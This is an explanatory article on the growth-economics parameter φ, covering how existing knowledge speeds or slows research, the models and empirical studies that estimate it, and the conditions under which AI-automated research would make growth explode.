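# Does existing knowledge speed or slow further research? Estimates of the knowledge-returns parameter

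## What does the knowledge-returns parameter measure?

The knowledge-returns parameter, φ (phi), is an exponent in growth economists' equation for research. It measures how the stock of existing knowledge changes what further research yields. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which economists call "standing on shoulders." If it is negative, earlier discoveries leave fewer or harder ideas to find, which they call "fishing out." Published estimates run from about one to well below zero. The disagreement matters for forecasts of long-run growth and for models in which machines take over research, where φ helps determine whether growth settles down or accelerates without limit.

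### The idea production function

An ordinary production function gives the number of cars that a factory turns out with so many workers and machines. The idea production function does the same for research. It gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and from the knowledge that researchers already have:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the knowledge stock, the level of accumulated ideas, and dA/dt is the amount it grows per year. S is research effort at a given time, usually measured as the number of researchers or as R&D spending divided by a researcher's wage. Dividing by the wage avoids counting higher salaries as more research. δ is a constant that sets the units, and it cancels out when we compare the same economy at two dates.

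The exponent λ is the crowding parameter. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. At λ = 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many, perhaps because several teams are pursuing the same result. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. They point out that a single firm is too small to notice the effect and sees its own research as having constant returns. Unlike φ, which measures how earlier discoveries affect current research, λ measures how researchers working at the same time affect one another.

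φ is a net figure. Jones and Williams define it as the balance of knowledge spillovers, which raise it, and fishing out, which lowers it. A value of zero could therefore mean that old knowledge has no bearing on new research, or that it helps and hinders in equal measure, and no estimate of φ alone can tell these apart.

The power-law form is a simplification too. Jones and Williams start from a general function in which the flow of ideas may rise or fall with A, and add the exponents later. Charles Jones's *Growth and Ideas* (2004) adopts the power law to keep the model simple. Under a power law, every doubling of A changes the yield of research by the same factor, however much knowledge already exists. Real fields may well behave differently in their early and late years, and a single φ would then be some kind of average over both.

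Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of knowledge:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

β is the difficulty parameter. It measures how fast the percentage growth that a fixed effort buys falls as A rises. The two equations are the same equation, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, admits to going back and forth between them in his own papers. The version with β has the convenience of a positive parameter. With φ, the sign shows at once whether past discoveries help or hinder.

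### Why productivity stands in for knowledge

Nobody can count ideas directly, so every study needs a stand-in for A. Studies of whole economies usually use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for.

The argument for it rests on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones's 2004 chapter uses computer chips as an example. To double output, a company can build a second identical factory and staff it with identical workers, without having to invent the chip again. Twice the labour and capital with the same designs should give twice the output. If output more than doubles, better designs are the natural explanation.

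Economists calculate TFP growth as the remainder of output growth after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and wages make up two thirds of national income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves about 1.33 for TFP. Jones's 2021 paper uses such a remainder to estimate the growth rate of A.

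Because TFP is a remainder, it includes any errors in the quantities subtracted to calculate it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists several possible sources of error. TFP depends on how the economist measures education and real GDP, how much output is attributed to labour and how much to capital, and what else the model includes. For instance, if a model attributes part of past growth to a better allocation of workers and capital, less is left to attribute to ideas, so A appears to have grown more slowly and the same researchers appear to have achieved less.

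For narrower questions, researchers can use other stand-ins, such as patent counts or the number of transistors on a chip, and the value of φ depends on which unit they choose.

### What happens when knowledge doubles

If an economy has a knowledge stock of 100 and its researchers add 2 units a year, knowledge grows at 2 per cent a year. If the stock then doubles to 200 while research effort stays the same, the equation multiplies the yearly flow of new ideas by 2^φ and the percentage growth rate by 2^(−β).

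| φ | β | New ideas per year, relative to before | Percentage growth, relative to before | Years for A to go from 100 to 200 | Years for A to go from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 37 | 43 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| −2.1 | 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 122 | about 1,050 |

At φ = 1, doubling the stock of knowledge doubles what the same researchers find each year, from 2 units to 4. Growth therefore stays at 2 per cent, and a constant number of researchers can sustain that rate indefinitely.

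When φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still speeds up research, but less than proportionally. With φ = 0.8, the researchers find about 3.5 units a year, which is more than before but increases the stock of 200 by only 1.74 per cent.

If φ = 0, the stock of knowledge has no net effect on how much researchers find. They still find 2 units a year when the stock doubles, so its growth rate halves.

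If φ is below zero, researchers find fewer units of knowledge each year than they used to. With φ = −2.1, the yearly flow falls to less than half a unit and growth falls to 0.23 per cent.

Jones's 2004 chapter illustrates the negative case with a pond that holds 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The analogy is only partly apt, because the pond eventually runs out of fish, while knowledge in the equation has no upper limit. Even at φ = −2.1, a constant research effort would keep adding to knowledge indefinitely, though the pace would soon become too slow to be useful within a human lifetime.

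### "Harder to find" is the weaker claim

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, did much to popularize the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find". The table shows why this is a much weaker claim than fishing out, although the two are easily confused.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom and his co-authors, tracks research productivity, the percentage growth of A divided by research effort. With λ = 1, that ratio equals δ · A^(−β), so it falls as knowledge accumulates whenever β is above zero, or equivalently φ is below one. Fishing out requires φ below zero. In the row for φ = 0.8, ideas are getting harder to find in the paper's sense because the same effort produces 13 per cent less growth, even though each researcher finds 74 per cent more ideas.

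Jones's 2021 paper distinguishes proportional improvements in productivity from unit improvements, and gives one example where unit improvements get harder and one where they get easier. For the US economy as a whole, he estimates β at about 3 if λ is 1, hence φ of about −2, so even unit improvements are becoming harder to achieve. For computer chips, he estimates β at about 0.2, hence φ of about 0.8, which implies that existing knowledge made further unit improvements easier. Doubling chip density still took 18 times as much research effort around 2010 as in the early 1970s, because each doubling required a larger absolute increase in density than the one before.

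Even a steep fall in research productivity therefore does not prove that ideas are being fished out. Klüppel and Knott make this point in *Are ideas being fished out?*, which estimates the knowledge production function for US firms and finds that the output of new knowledge increases with the existing stock. Research productivity still declined from year to year after they had modelled the contributions of knowledge and research labour. In the notation above, that remaining decline looks like a fall in δ, which the simple model holds constant. This makes φ hard to estimate from a long time series, because A also rises over time, and a slow fall in δ from an unrelated cause can be mistaken for a low or negative φ.

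### Where the dispute began

Paul Romer's 1990 model, on which this literature builds, sets φ equal to one. Jones's 2004 chapter notes that two other founding models of the period, by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, make essentially the same assumption. Romer's intuitive reason for including A in the equation was that an engineer today can draw on a century of solved design problems that an equally schooled engineer a hundred years ago could not. This supports a positive φ, but not specifically a value of one, at which doubling knowledge doubles what each researcher produces. Romer chose that value partly because it made the algebra tractable, and he regarded whether research opportunities were petering out as an empirical question.

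With φ = 1, the term in A drops out of the growth-rate equation, and percentage growth depends on research effort alone. Adding researchers then makes growth permanently faster, and if their number rises steadily, growth keeps accelerating. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which long-run growth depends on factors such as the population growth rate. Erdil and colleagues call the resulting equation, with its exponents left free, the Jones law of motion.

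Part of the vocabulary is older than that. Griliches (1989), writing about the apparent decline in US patenting, thanks Bronwyn Hall for access to an unpublished 1988 paper titled "Fishing Out or Crowding Out". By 1997 Jones and Williams were using "fishing out" and "standing on shoulders" for the two directions φ can take.

### Balanced growth and the returns to research effort

In the doubling example research effort stood still. In most rich countries it has grown for decades, and the model then behaves quite differently.

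Balanced growth is a path on which knowledge and research effort each grow at a constant percentage rate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the growth-rate equation requires S^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If g_S and g_A are the two growth rates, that means λ · g_S = β · g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) · g_S = r · g_S

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, meaning the percentage by which A eventually rises for each one per cent rise in S. With Jones's US figures, λ = 1 and β = 3, r is one third, so research effort that grows by 3 per cent a year sustains knowledge growth of 1 per cent a year. The full effect of a rise in S takes time. If a country doubles its researchers once and then holds the number steady, knowledge grows faster for a while, but the higher A gradually lowers the growth rate again, leaving the knowledge stock about 26 per cent above the path it would otherwise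 have followed.

Balanced growth is possible for any φ below one, including strongly negative values, as long as research effort keeps growing, so "ideas are getting harder to find" does not by itself predict stagnation. The online essay *Draft for comment* makes the same argument in response to what it considers a misreading of the paper by Bloom and his co-authors among people outside academic economics. But research effort may not keep growing. In Jones's simplest model, researchers are a fixed share of the population, so knowledge can grow in the long run only if the population does. His 2021 paper lists slowing or negative population growth among the reasons growth could fade.

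On a balanced path, the growth rates g_A and g_S determine only r, the ratio λ/β. An r of one third is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 3, which makes φ equal to −2, but also with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, which makes φ equal to −0.5. Estimating φ from these rates therefore requires assuming a value for λ. The formula for r does not apply to Romer's case, in which β is zero and r has no finite value.

Papers differ in what they use each letter to mean. In Jones and Williams, an r with a tilde is the social rate of return to R&D, roughly the extra consumption that society gains in the next period by moving one unit of output into research in this one. Their conservative figure of 30 per cent is close to one third, but it is a different quantity from λ/β. In many growth models, r is the interest rate. Erdil and colleagues write I for research effort and θ for the constant δ. Jones's 2004 chapter first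 uses λ for a factor that scales up a factory's inputs, then some pages later for the crowding parameter. The symbol φ is not reserved for knowledge returns either. The safest check is to look at the left-hand side of the equation, because an exponent on A of 0.8 in an equation for dA/dt describes the same research process as an exponent of −0.2 in an equation for the percentage growth rate.

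## How can earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones?

The idea production function doesn't explain why a larger stock of knowledge would change what research yields. Earlier discoveries can hinder later ones by raising the standard that a new idea has to beat, or by giving each new researcher more to learn. They can help by supplying methods, materials and components for new ideas. These effects can occur in the same field at once, and φ measures only their net effect.

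### Search against a rising standard

Suppose a chemist tests one compound after another, and a compound matters only if it works better than the best one so far. Improvements become rarer as the best one gets better, even though the untested compounds don't get any worse.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, turned this process into a model of growth. His researchers sample production techniques from probability distributions, and the best techniques so far make up the technological frontier. How quickly research gets harder then depends on how often very good draws turn up. A convenient way to describe this is the Pareto distribution:

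Pr(Q > q) = q^(−κ), for q ≥ 1

Q is the productivity of a randomly drawn idea, and κ (kappa) is the tail exponent. Outstanding ideas are rarer when κ is high. One idea in ten has a productivity above 10 when κ = 1, but only one in 1,000 does when κ = 3.

After N draws, the probability that none of them exceeds q is (1 − q^(−κ))^N, which is close to exp(−N · q^(−κ)) when N is large. Charles Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, makes this expression exact by letting the number of ideas from each research project vary at random. If we now write q as x · N^(1/κ), N cancels:

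Pr(best draw ≤ x · N^(1/κ)) = exp(−x^(−κ))

The right-hand side does not depend on N. The median of the best draw, or any other percentile, must therefore grow in proportion to N^(1/κ). Leaving out a constant, this gives

A = N^(1/κ), or equivalently N = A^κ

At κ = 3, reaching a knowledge stock of 5 takes 125 draws, reaching 10 takes 1,000 and reaching 20 takes 8,000. Going from 10 to 20 therefore takes 7,000 draws, eight times the 875 needed to go from 5 to 10.

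If each unit of research effort makes one draw a year, then dN/dt = S, and differentiating A = N^(1/κ) gives

dA/dt = (1/κ) · N^(1/κ − 1) · S = (1/κ) · S · A^(1 − κ)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − κ, so the difficulty parameter β equals κ. Fishing out occurs when κ exceeds one.

Multiplying the chance of an improvement by its size gives the same result. A draw beats the current best with probability A^(−κ). When it does, the improvement is typically a fixed percentage of A, so its absolute size grows in proportion to A. The table shows how each factor changes when A doubles.

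| κ | φ | Chance that a draw beats the best, relative to before | Size of an improvement, relative to before | New knowledge per draw, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 2 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |

The top row has the same φ as Charles Jones's estimate for computer chips, and the bottom row is close to his estimate for the US economy. In the top row, φ is positive even though the researchers learn nothing from earlier ideas. They draw new ideas blindly, and past discoveries only raise the standard for them. φ is still positive because the size of each success is proportional to what already exists. A positive φ therefore doesn't prove that researchers are building on earlier work.

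### Why the distribution has to be Pareto

Kortum had a reason for choosing this distribution besides convenience. An earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), sets out to explain three trends in the United States. The number of scientists and engineers in industrial research had grown dramatically since 1957, manufacturing productivity had kept rising, and the yearly number of patents from domestic research had stayed roughly flat.

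Any continuous distribution of idea quality can explain why patenting has stayed flat. If an inventor can patent only an idea that beats all earlier ones, the hundredth idea has a one in a hundred chance of qualifying, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of patents is 2.9 after 10 ideas, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Research effort therefore has to keep growing to hold the yearly number of patents steady.

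Steady productivity growth is harder to explain. If the number of patents per year is constant and productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage, however advanced the technology already is. Only the Pareto distribution has this property. Under it, the chance that an idea better than A is at least 10 per cent better is 1.1^(−κ), whatever the value of A. With a thinner tail, percentage improvements would shrink on average as technology advanced, and productivity growth would slow even if patenting stayed constant.

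In the model, productivity grows at 1/κ times the growth rate of cumulative research, so 1/κ is the returns to research effort, r. (Kortum writes 1/κ as λ, which here has nothing to do with crowding.) Kortum notes that econometric estimates of r were generally below 0.1, which would put κ above 10 and φ below −9. It would be wrong to read such an extreme value as a finding about φ, because with those estimates industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth, and something else must account for the rest.

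### Learning where to look

Researchers in the 1994 model never learn, because they always draw from the same distribution. Kortum describes this as a simplification and suggests that successful research could also create general knowledge that improves later draws. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of lecture notes on his model, works out a simple version of this idea, in which the worst technology a researcher might find is always a fixed fraction of the current best. As the frontier advances, researchers stop drawing outdated technologies, so their chance of beating the frontier no longer falls. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth, and φ equals one even if κ is large.

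Between no learning and complete learning there is a range of possibilities. Suppose that the worst possible draw improves in proportion to A^σ, where σ (sigma) is zero if researchers learn nothing from past discoveries and one if their search keeps up fully. The chance that a draw beats the frontier is then (A^σ/A)^κ, and

φ = 1 − κ · (1 − σ)

Here κ measures how much earlier discoveries hinder later ones, and σ measures how much they help. With κ = 3, φ is −2 if σ is zero, −0.5 if σ is one half, and zero if σ is two thirds. An estimate of zero for φ could also come from κ = 1 with no learning.

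Patent data can help narrow down σ, because the model ties it to the number of patents per researcher. At σ = 1, that number would stay constant, but it fell. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* uses this decline to put an upper limit on spillovers, because the model could not account for it if they were too strong. The argument only works if inventors kept patenting the same share of their improvements. Kortum had earlier concluded, using a different model, that this share must have fallen. His 1994 paper cites surveys of R&D managers that suggest otherwise, but does not settle the question.

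### The burden of knowledge

In Kortum's model, researchers arrive fully trained, whereas real researchers have to study first. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that they have more to study as knowledge accumulates. They can spend longer in education, which leaves less of their career for inventing, or they can specialise and rely on colleagues for knowledge outside their field. He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the architecture but needed Federico Faggin, who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

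Benjamin Jones looked for both responses in about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents do not list inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes with a public birthday website, which gave him dates of birth for some 56,000 people. He found that:

- the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological fields;
- the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade;
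- inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next, which he interprets as a 6 per cent increase in specialisation per decade.

He points out that the inventors with known ages are not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also hold among them.

Teams could have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. Benjamin Jones compared patents from the same period, measuring the depth of knowledge behind each one by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Where the knowledge was already very deep, an increase of one standard deviation in depth went with about one extra inventor. Cheaper communication alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

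Age at first invention, however, hardly differed between fields. It was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields, which seems to conflict with the theory, because fields with more to learn should require longer training. Benjamin Jones explains this through career choice. Fields that are hard to enter attract fewer people, so entrants face less competition, and incomes even out. In his model, inventors in these fields learn a narrower area, while their total education stays the same. The explanation is coherent, but he designed the model to account for these facts, so they are not an independent test of it.

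What the burden does to φ can be read off his growth equation, which includes it beside a separate term for the direct effect of knowledge. With simpler symbols, the result is

φ = χ − η · ω

χ (chi) is the direct effect, which is positive if discoveries open up opportunities and negative if they use them up. ω (omega) is the percentage by which researchers narrow their expertise for each 1 per cent rise in knowledge, and η (eta) is the percentage of output that they lose for each 1 per cent of narrowing. If χ is 0.5, η is 1 and ω is 0.8, then φ is −0.3. The field would look fished out even though each discovery created new opportunities.

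Benjamin Jones accepts that the burden of learning could be the real cause of what other economists call fishing out, or could slow research in addition to it. His patent data suggest that ω is positive but provide no value for η, so they cannot show how much of φ the burden explains. The distinction matters in practice because better teaching or tools could reduce the burden of learning but would not increase the number of ideas left to find.

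### Combining old ideas

Old ideas can also be ingredients of new ones. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares research to plant breeding, in which crossing existing varieties produces new ones. Ten ideas can form 45 different pairs and 20 can form 190, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair had the same small chance of producing a new idea each year, the flow of new ideas would rise with the square of the stock, and φ would be about 2.

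Weitzman's main point is that the number of promising combinations soon outgrows researchers' capacity to develop them into usable ideas. After that, more combinations only lengthen the queue. If each researcher can develop a fixed number per year, and a constant share of those succeeds, the flow of new ideas depends on research effort alone and φ drops to zero. φ could stay somewhat above zero if a longer queue allowed researchers to pick better candidates.

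Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) adds recombination to Kortum's search model and shows that steady growth does not require a Pareto distribution. With a thin-tailed distribution, such as Pr(Q > q) = e^(−q), the best of N draws is roughly the natural logarithm of N, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 draws and 13.8 for a million. Doubling the best result therefore requires squaring the number of draws, which at first seems more than any realistic growth in research could achieve.

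If a recipe may include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes, which is 1,024 for 10 ingredients and about a million for 20. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes, which is what it takes to double the quality of the best one. That quality therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, so does A.

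The value of φ in such a model depends on whether researchers have to test the recipes. If research adds ingredients in proportion to effort and evaluating the resulting recipes takes no effort, each unit of effort raises A by the same amount, so φ is zero. But if researchers have to test recipes one at a time, A grows only with the logarithm of cumulative effort, and dA/dt = S · e^(−A). The yield of research then falls faster than under any fixed negative φ. Forty ingredients make about a trillion possible recipes, so Weitzman's limit on processing matters a great deal.

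The balance between help and hindrance may also shift as knowledge accumulates. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, build a model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and human researchers then recombine it. Researchers have few ideas to work with when there is too little condensed knowledge and cannot take it all in when there is too much, so research productivity (percentage growth per researcher) follows an inverted U. With AI technology held constant, their equations imply that φ is above one before the peak, equal to one at the peak and below one after it, becoming negative only some way further on. They assume the shape of this curve and do not estimate where any real field lies on it.

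### Testing whether access helps

It is hard to measure how much existing knowledge helps later research, because important discoveries attract more follow-up work wherever they are. A heavily cited article from a good institution might owe its influence to the institution or to its own importance. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) found a case in which these two effects can be separated.

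They studied biological resource centres, which collect, verify and distribute cell lines, microorganisms and other living materials. Biologists who want to build on a published result often need the organism or cells behind it, and informal exchange between laboratories is unreliable. In the 1970s, for example, dozens of widely used cell lines were found to be contaminated with a vigorous line called HeLa, casting doubt on years of cancer research. Long-term storage also matters. The bacterium *Thermus aquaticus*, from the hot springs of Yellowstone, had no obvious practical use when the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) accepted it. More than 15 years after its discovery, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA.

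The ATCC, the largest such centre, sometimes took over materials from smaller collections for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. MIT News reports that the study followed 108 articles whose materials were moved in this way and 108 similar articles for comparison. Because each article existed before the move, the importance of the original discovery cannot explain a later change in its citations. In their 2010 draft, Furman and Stern also adjust for the article's age and the calendar year, and estimate that the move increased citations by 57 to 135 per cent. An article with 10 citations a year would have gained roughly 6 to 14 more a year.

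This is strong evidence that access to earlier work affects what later researchers do. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of research, because some of the scientists who cited these articles might otherwise have used different materials and produced equally good work.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied how scientists' output changed when the First World War, and the boycott of scientists from the Central Powers that followed, interrupted the exchange of research between the two sides. To separate this interruption from the war's many other effects on science, they compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. The first group's output fell relative to the second's, with fewer papers in top journals, less work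 that earned Nobel nominations, and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

This study measures what scientists produced, so it avoids part of the problem with citations. It also suggests that averages can mislead, because a small amount of the very best work seems to provide much of the help.

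### Why helpful knowledge can go with a negative φ

Neither experiment changed how much the world had already discovered. Moving a cell line to the ATCC made it easier to obtain, but the original finding had already been made. The boycott kept German papers from British readers but did not undo the discoveries in them. Any depletion of ideas was therefore the same with and without access, so it cancels out of the comparison. The comparison measures the gross effect of knowledge, which is the help it gives to those who can use it. φ is the net effect, after subtracting the ways in which the same knowledge makes further progress harder.

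In the search model, access to earlier work can make researchers much more productive even while research gets harder. Suppose κ = 3 and the knowledge stock rises from 1 to 4. If researchers cannot use earlier work at all, σ is zero, φ is −2, and the yield of a given research effort falls to one sixteenth of its original level. If access to earlier work raises σ to one half, φ is −0.5 and the yield falls only to one half. A perfect study of access would find that it makes researchers eight times as productive, although φ would still be negative.

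Access studies also capture only part of the burden of knowledge. They include the time working scientists spend reading, but not the longer training the next generation may need. Estimating φ from such an experiment would require adding the effects of both the longer training and the depletion. No experiment can undo a discovery to see what research would have yielded without it.

### Following the effect over time

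Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, asked whether earlier discoveries have become more or less helpful to later ones. They took a random sample of 12,592 patents, one in a hundred of those granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992, and traced their 81,777 citations to earlier patents. They treated a citation as a sign that the later invention used the earlier idea.

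They modelled the chance of a citation as the product of three factors: how useful the older generation of ideas was initially, how much of it later inventions had made obsolete, and how likely inventors were to have heard of it. In the model, obsolescence depends on the number of inventions since, while awareness depends on the number of years. Measuring obsolescence by inventions instead of years reduced the unexplained variation by about 30 per cent.

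News of an idea spread quickly, with an average delay of one to two years. The rate at which ideas became obsolete rose from about 3 per cent a year at the start of the twentieth century to between 10 and 12 per cent in 1990. Even after allowing for this, the average idea from the beginning of the century had helped later inventors about five times as much as the average recent one. Caballero and Jaffe added up the contributions of all earlier ideas and estimated that the effective stock of public knowledge fell by about 30 per cent between 1960 and 1990, even though inventors had more patents to draw on than ever.

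The estimated decline roughly matches the fall in patents per researcher, but it depends heavily on how one interprets citations. The average patent cited about 5 earlier patents in 1975 and 7.6 in 1992. Caballero and Jaffe attribute this increase to changes in citation practice, such as computerised searching. If inventors were instead making more use of old knowledge, the effective stock would have risen after 1975. They reject this possibility partly because actual research productivity did not rise, so the agreement between the two series is less independent than it appears. The decline in predicted research productivity is also much flatter when they assume that every generation of ideas was equally useful to begin with. They describe their specific results as closer to "provocative conjectures", and Kortum adds that their theory does not explain the decline.

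Klüppel and Knott's positive estimate for US firms comes closer to measuring φ than any study of access or citations does. But if all firms draw on a common pool of ideas, each discovery makes research harder for everyone at about the same time. Comparing firms with more and less knowledge would miss this shared loss. The loss could account for the year-to-year decline that their model left unexplained, but so could a fall in researchers' average ability. Their result is therefore better evidence that firms do not exhaust their own opportunities than that the economy is not using up its ideas.

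## Which values would let growth explode?

The same value of φ can lead to fading growth, steady growth or an explosion, depending on how research effort changes as knowledge accumulates. Effort may stay fixed, or it may grow with the population for reasons unrelated to research. If machines do the research, discoveries can increase research effort, and growth can then explode at values of φ that would otherwise rule it out.

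### Fixed effort

With a constant number of researchers, growth explodes only if φ exceeds one. It stays constant if φ equals one, as in the earlier doubling example, and fades if φ is below one.

Suppose φ is 1.2 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes about 32 years and the second about 28. The times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into 250 years. More generally, if the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt is 1 + ε (epsilon) and growth starts at g₀, A reaches infinity after

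T = 1/(ε · g₀)

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a study of when explosive growth in AI research would occur, uses an equivalent formula. Published estimates of φ reach only about one, so a fixed research effort would probably not be enough to make growth explode.

### Effort that grows with the population

If research effort grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A, written g, changes according to

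(dg/dt)/g = λ · n − (1 − φ) · g

Adding researchers raises the growth rate, while the rising difficulty of research lowers it, and this second effect is stronger when growth is fast. As long as φ is below one, growth therefore settles at the balanced rate, λn/(1 − φ), whether it starts above or below that rate.

Growth can take a long time to reach its eventual rate. With φ = 0.8, λ = 1 and effort growing at 3 per cent a year, that rate is 15 per cent, but an economy starting at 2 per cent would have reached only 7.5 per cent after 62 years. Growth can therefore accelerate for generations without exploding. Even at φ = 1, where growth never stops accelerating, A remains finite at every date.

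Very low values of φ may cause cycles instead of explosive growth. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, model an economy in which old knowledge becomes obsolete. If the knowledge stock rises above its balanced path, research can become so difficult that new discoveries no longer make up for obsolescence. The stock then shrinks, research becomes easier again, and knowledge can overshoot in the other direction. They describe the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, so these cycles are possible in the model but aren't a forecast for any real economy.

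### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. A then measures the efficiency of the software. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = C · A, where L is AI labour and C is computing power. Putting C · A in place of S gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^φ = δ · C^λ · A^(φ + λ)

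With computing power held constant, this is the same equation as for fixed effort, except that the exponent on A is now φ + λ. Growth therefore explodes if φ + λ exceeds one. Since β = 1 − φ, this is the same as λ exceeding β, and for any φ below one it is also the same as r = λ/β exceeding one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, state the condition in terms of r. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent φ + λ, which crosses one at the same point.)

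A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises A by r per cent, which raises AI research effort by another r per cent. If r is above one, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and growth starting at 2 per cent a year.

| φ | φ + λ | r | Growth after A has doubled | First doubling | Second doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
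| −2.1 | −1.1 | 0.32 | 0.47% | 78 years | 336 years | Growth fades |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 35 years | 35 years | Growth stays at 2% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 5 | 3.5% | 27 years | 15 years | Infinity after about 62 years |

At φ = −2.1, AI research helps, since the first doubling would take 122 years with fixed effort. But the gain in research labour is too small to offset the rising difficulty.

At φ = 0.8, ε is 0.8, so A reaches infinity after 1/(0.8 × 0.02) = 62.5 years. Most of the increase comes at the end. When A has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its original level, only three months remain.

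A positive φ is therefore not enough for an explosion. If φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the exponent φ + λ is only 0.8, and growth fades even though existing knowledge makes research easier. A negative φ rules out an explosion through this loop, because λ is at most one and the exponent is then below one.

This last conclusion holds only if doubling A doubles research effort. If a 1 per cent rise in A instead raises effort by k per cent, the exponent becomes φ + kλ. With k = 2 and λ = 1, growth would explode even at φ = −0.5. Assuming k = 1 is natural for software efficiency but not for an economy's total factor productivity, which has no fixed relationship to the number of AI researchers.

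Data from a balanced growth path reveal only r, so they can show whether this loop would explode, but not how soon. An r of 5 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.2, which gives the 62.5 years above, or from λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, in which case A would take 125 years to reach infinity.

### Loops through software, hardware and output

If φ is about −2.1 for the economy as a whole, automating general research would not seem to lead to explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion can change when several fields contribute to one another's research. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour. Higher output also pays for more research, including more chips for running AI systems.

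The growth rate of AI labour is then the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and output. Suppose AI can do a share f of the tasks in a field, and a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises total effort there by f per cent. With λ = 1, this eventually raises the field's knowledge stock by f/β per cent. Adding up the effects on AI labour, and assuming that wages make up two thirds of national income, growth explodes if

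f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + 1.5 · f_G/β_G + f_Y > 1

The subscripts stand for software research, hardware research, general research and the production of ordinary output. Each term measures how much a 1 per cent increase in AI labour further increases AI labour through one feedback loop.

| Term | How the loop works | β | Value if AI does all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_S/β_S | Better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips | about 1 | 1 |
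| f_H/β_H | Better chips run more AI researchers for the same money | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1.5 · f_G/β_G | General research raises productivity, and the extra output pays for more chips | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| f_Y | AI workers produce output, which pays for more chips | none | 1 |

The factor of 1.5 comes from capital accumulation. A 1 per cent rise in productivity first raises output by 1 per cent. If people save a constant share of their income, the capital stock eventually grows by 1 per cent too, and since capital accounts for a third of output, this adds another third of a per cent. That increase leads to more saving, which adds a ninth of a per cent, and so on, for a total of 1.5 per cent.

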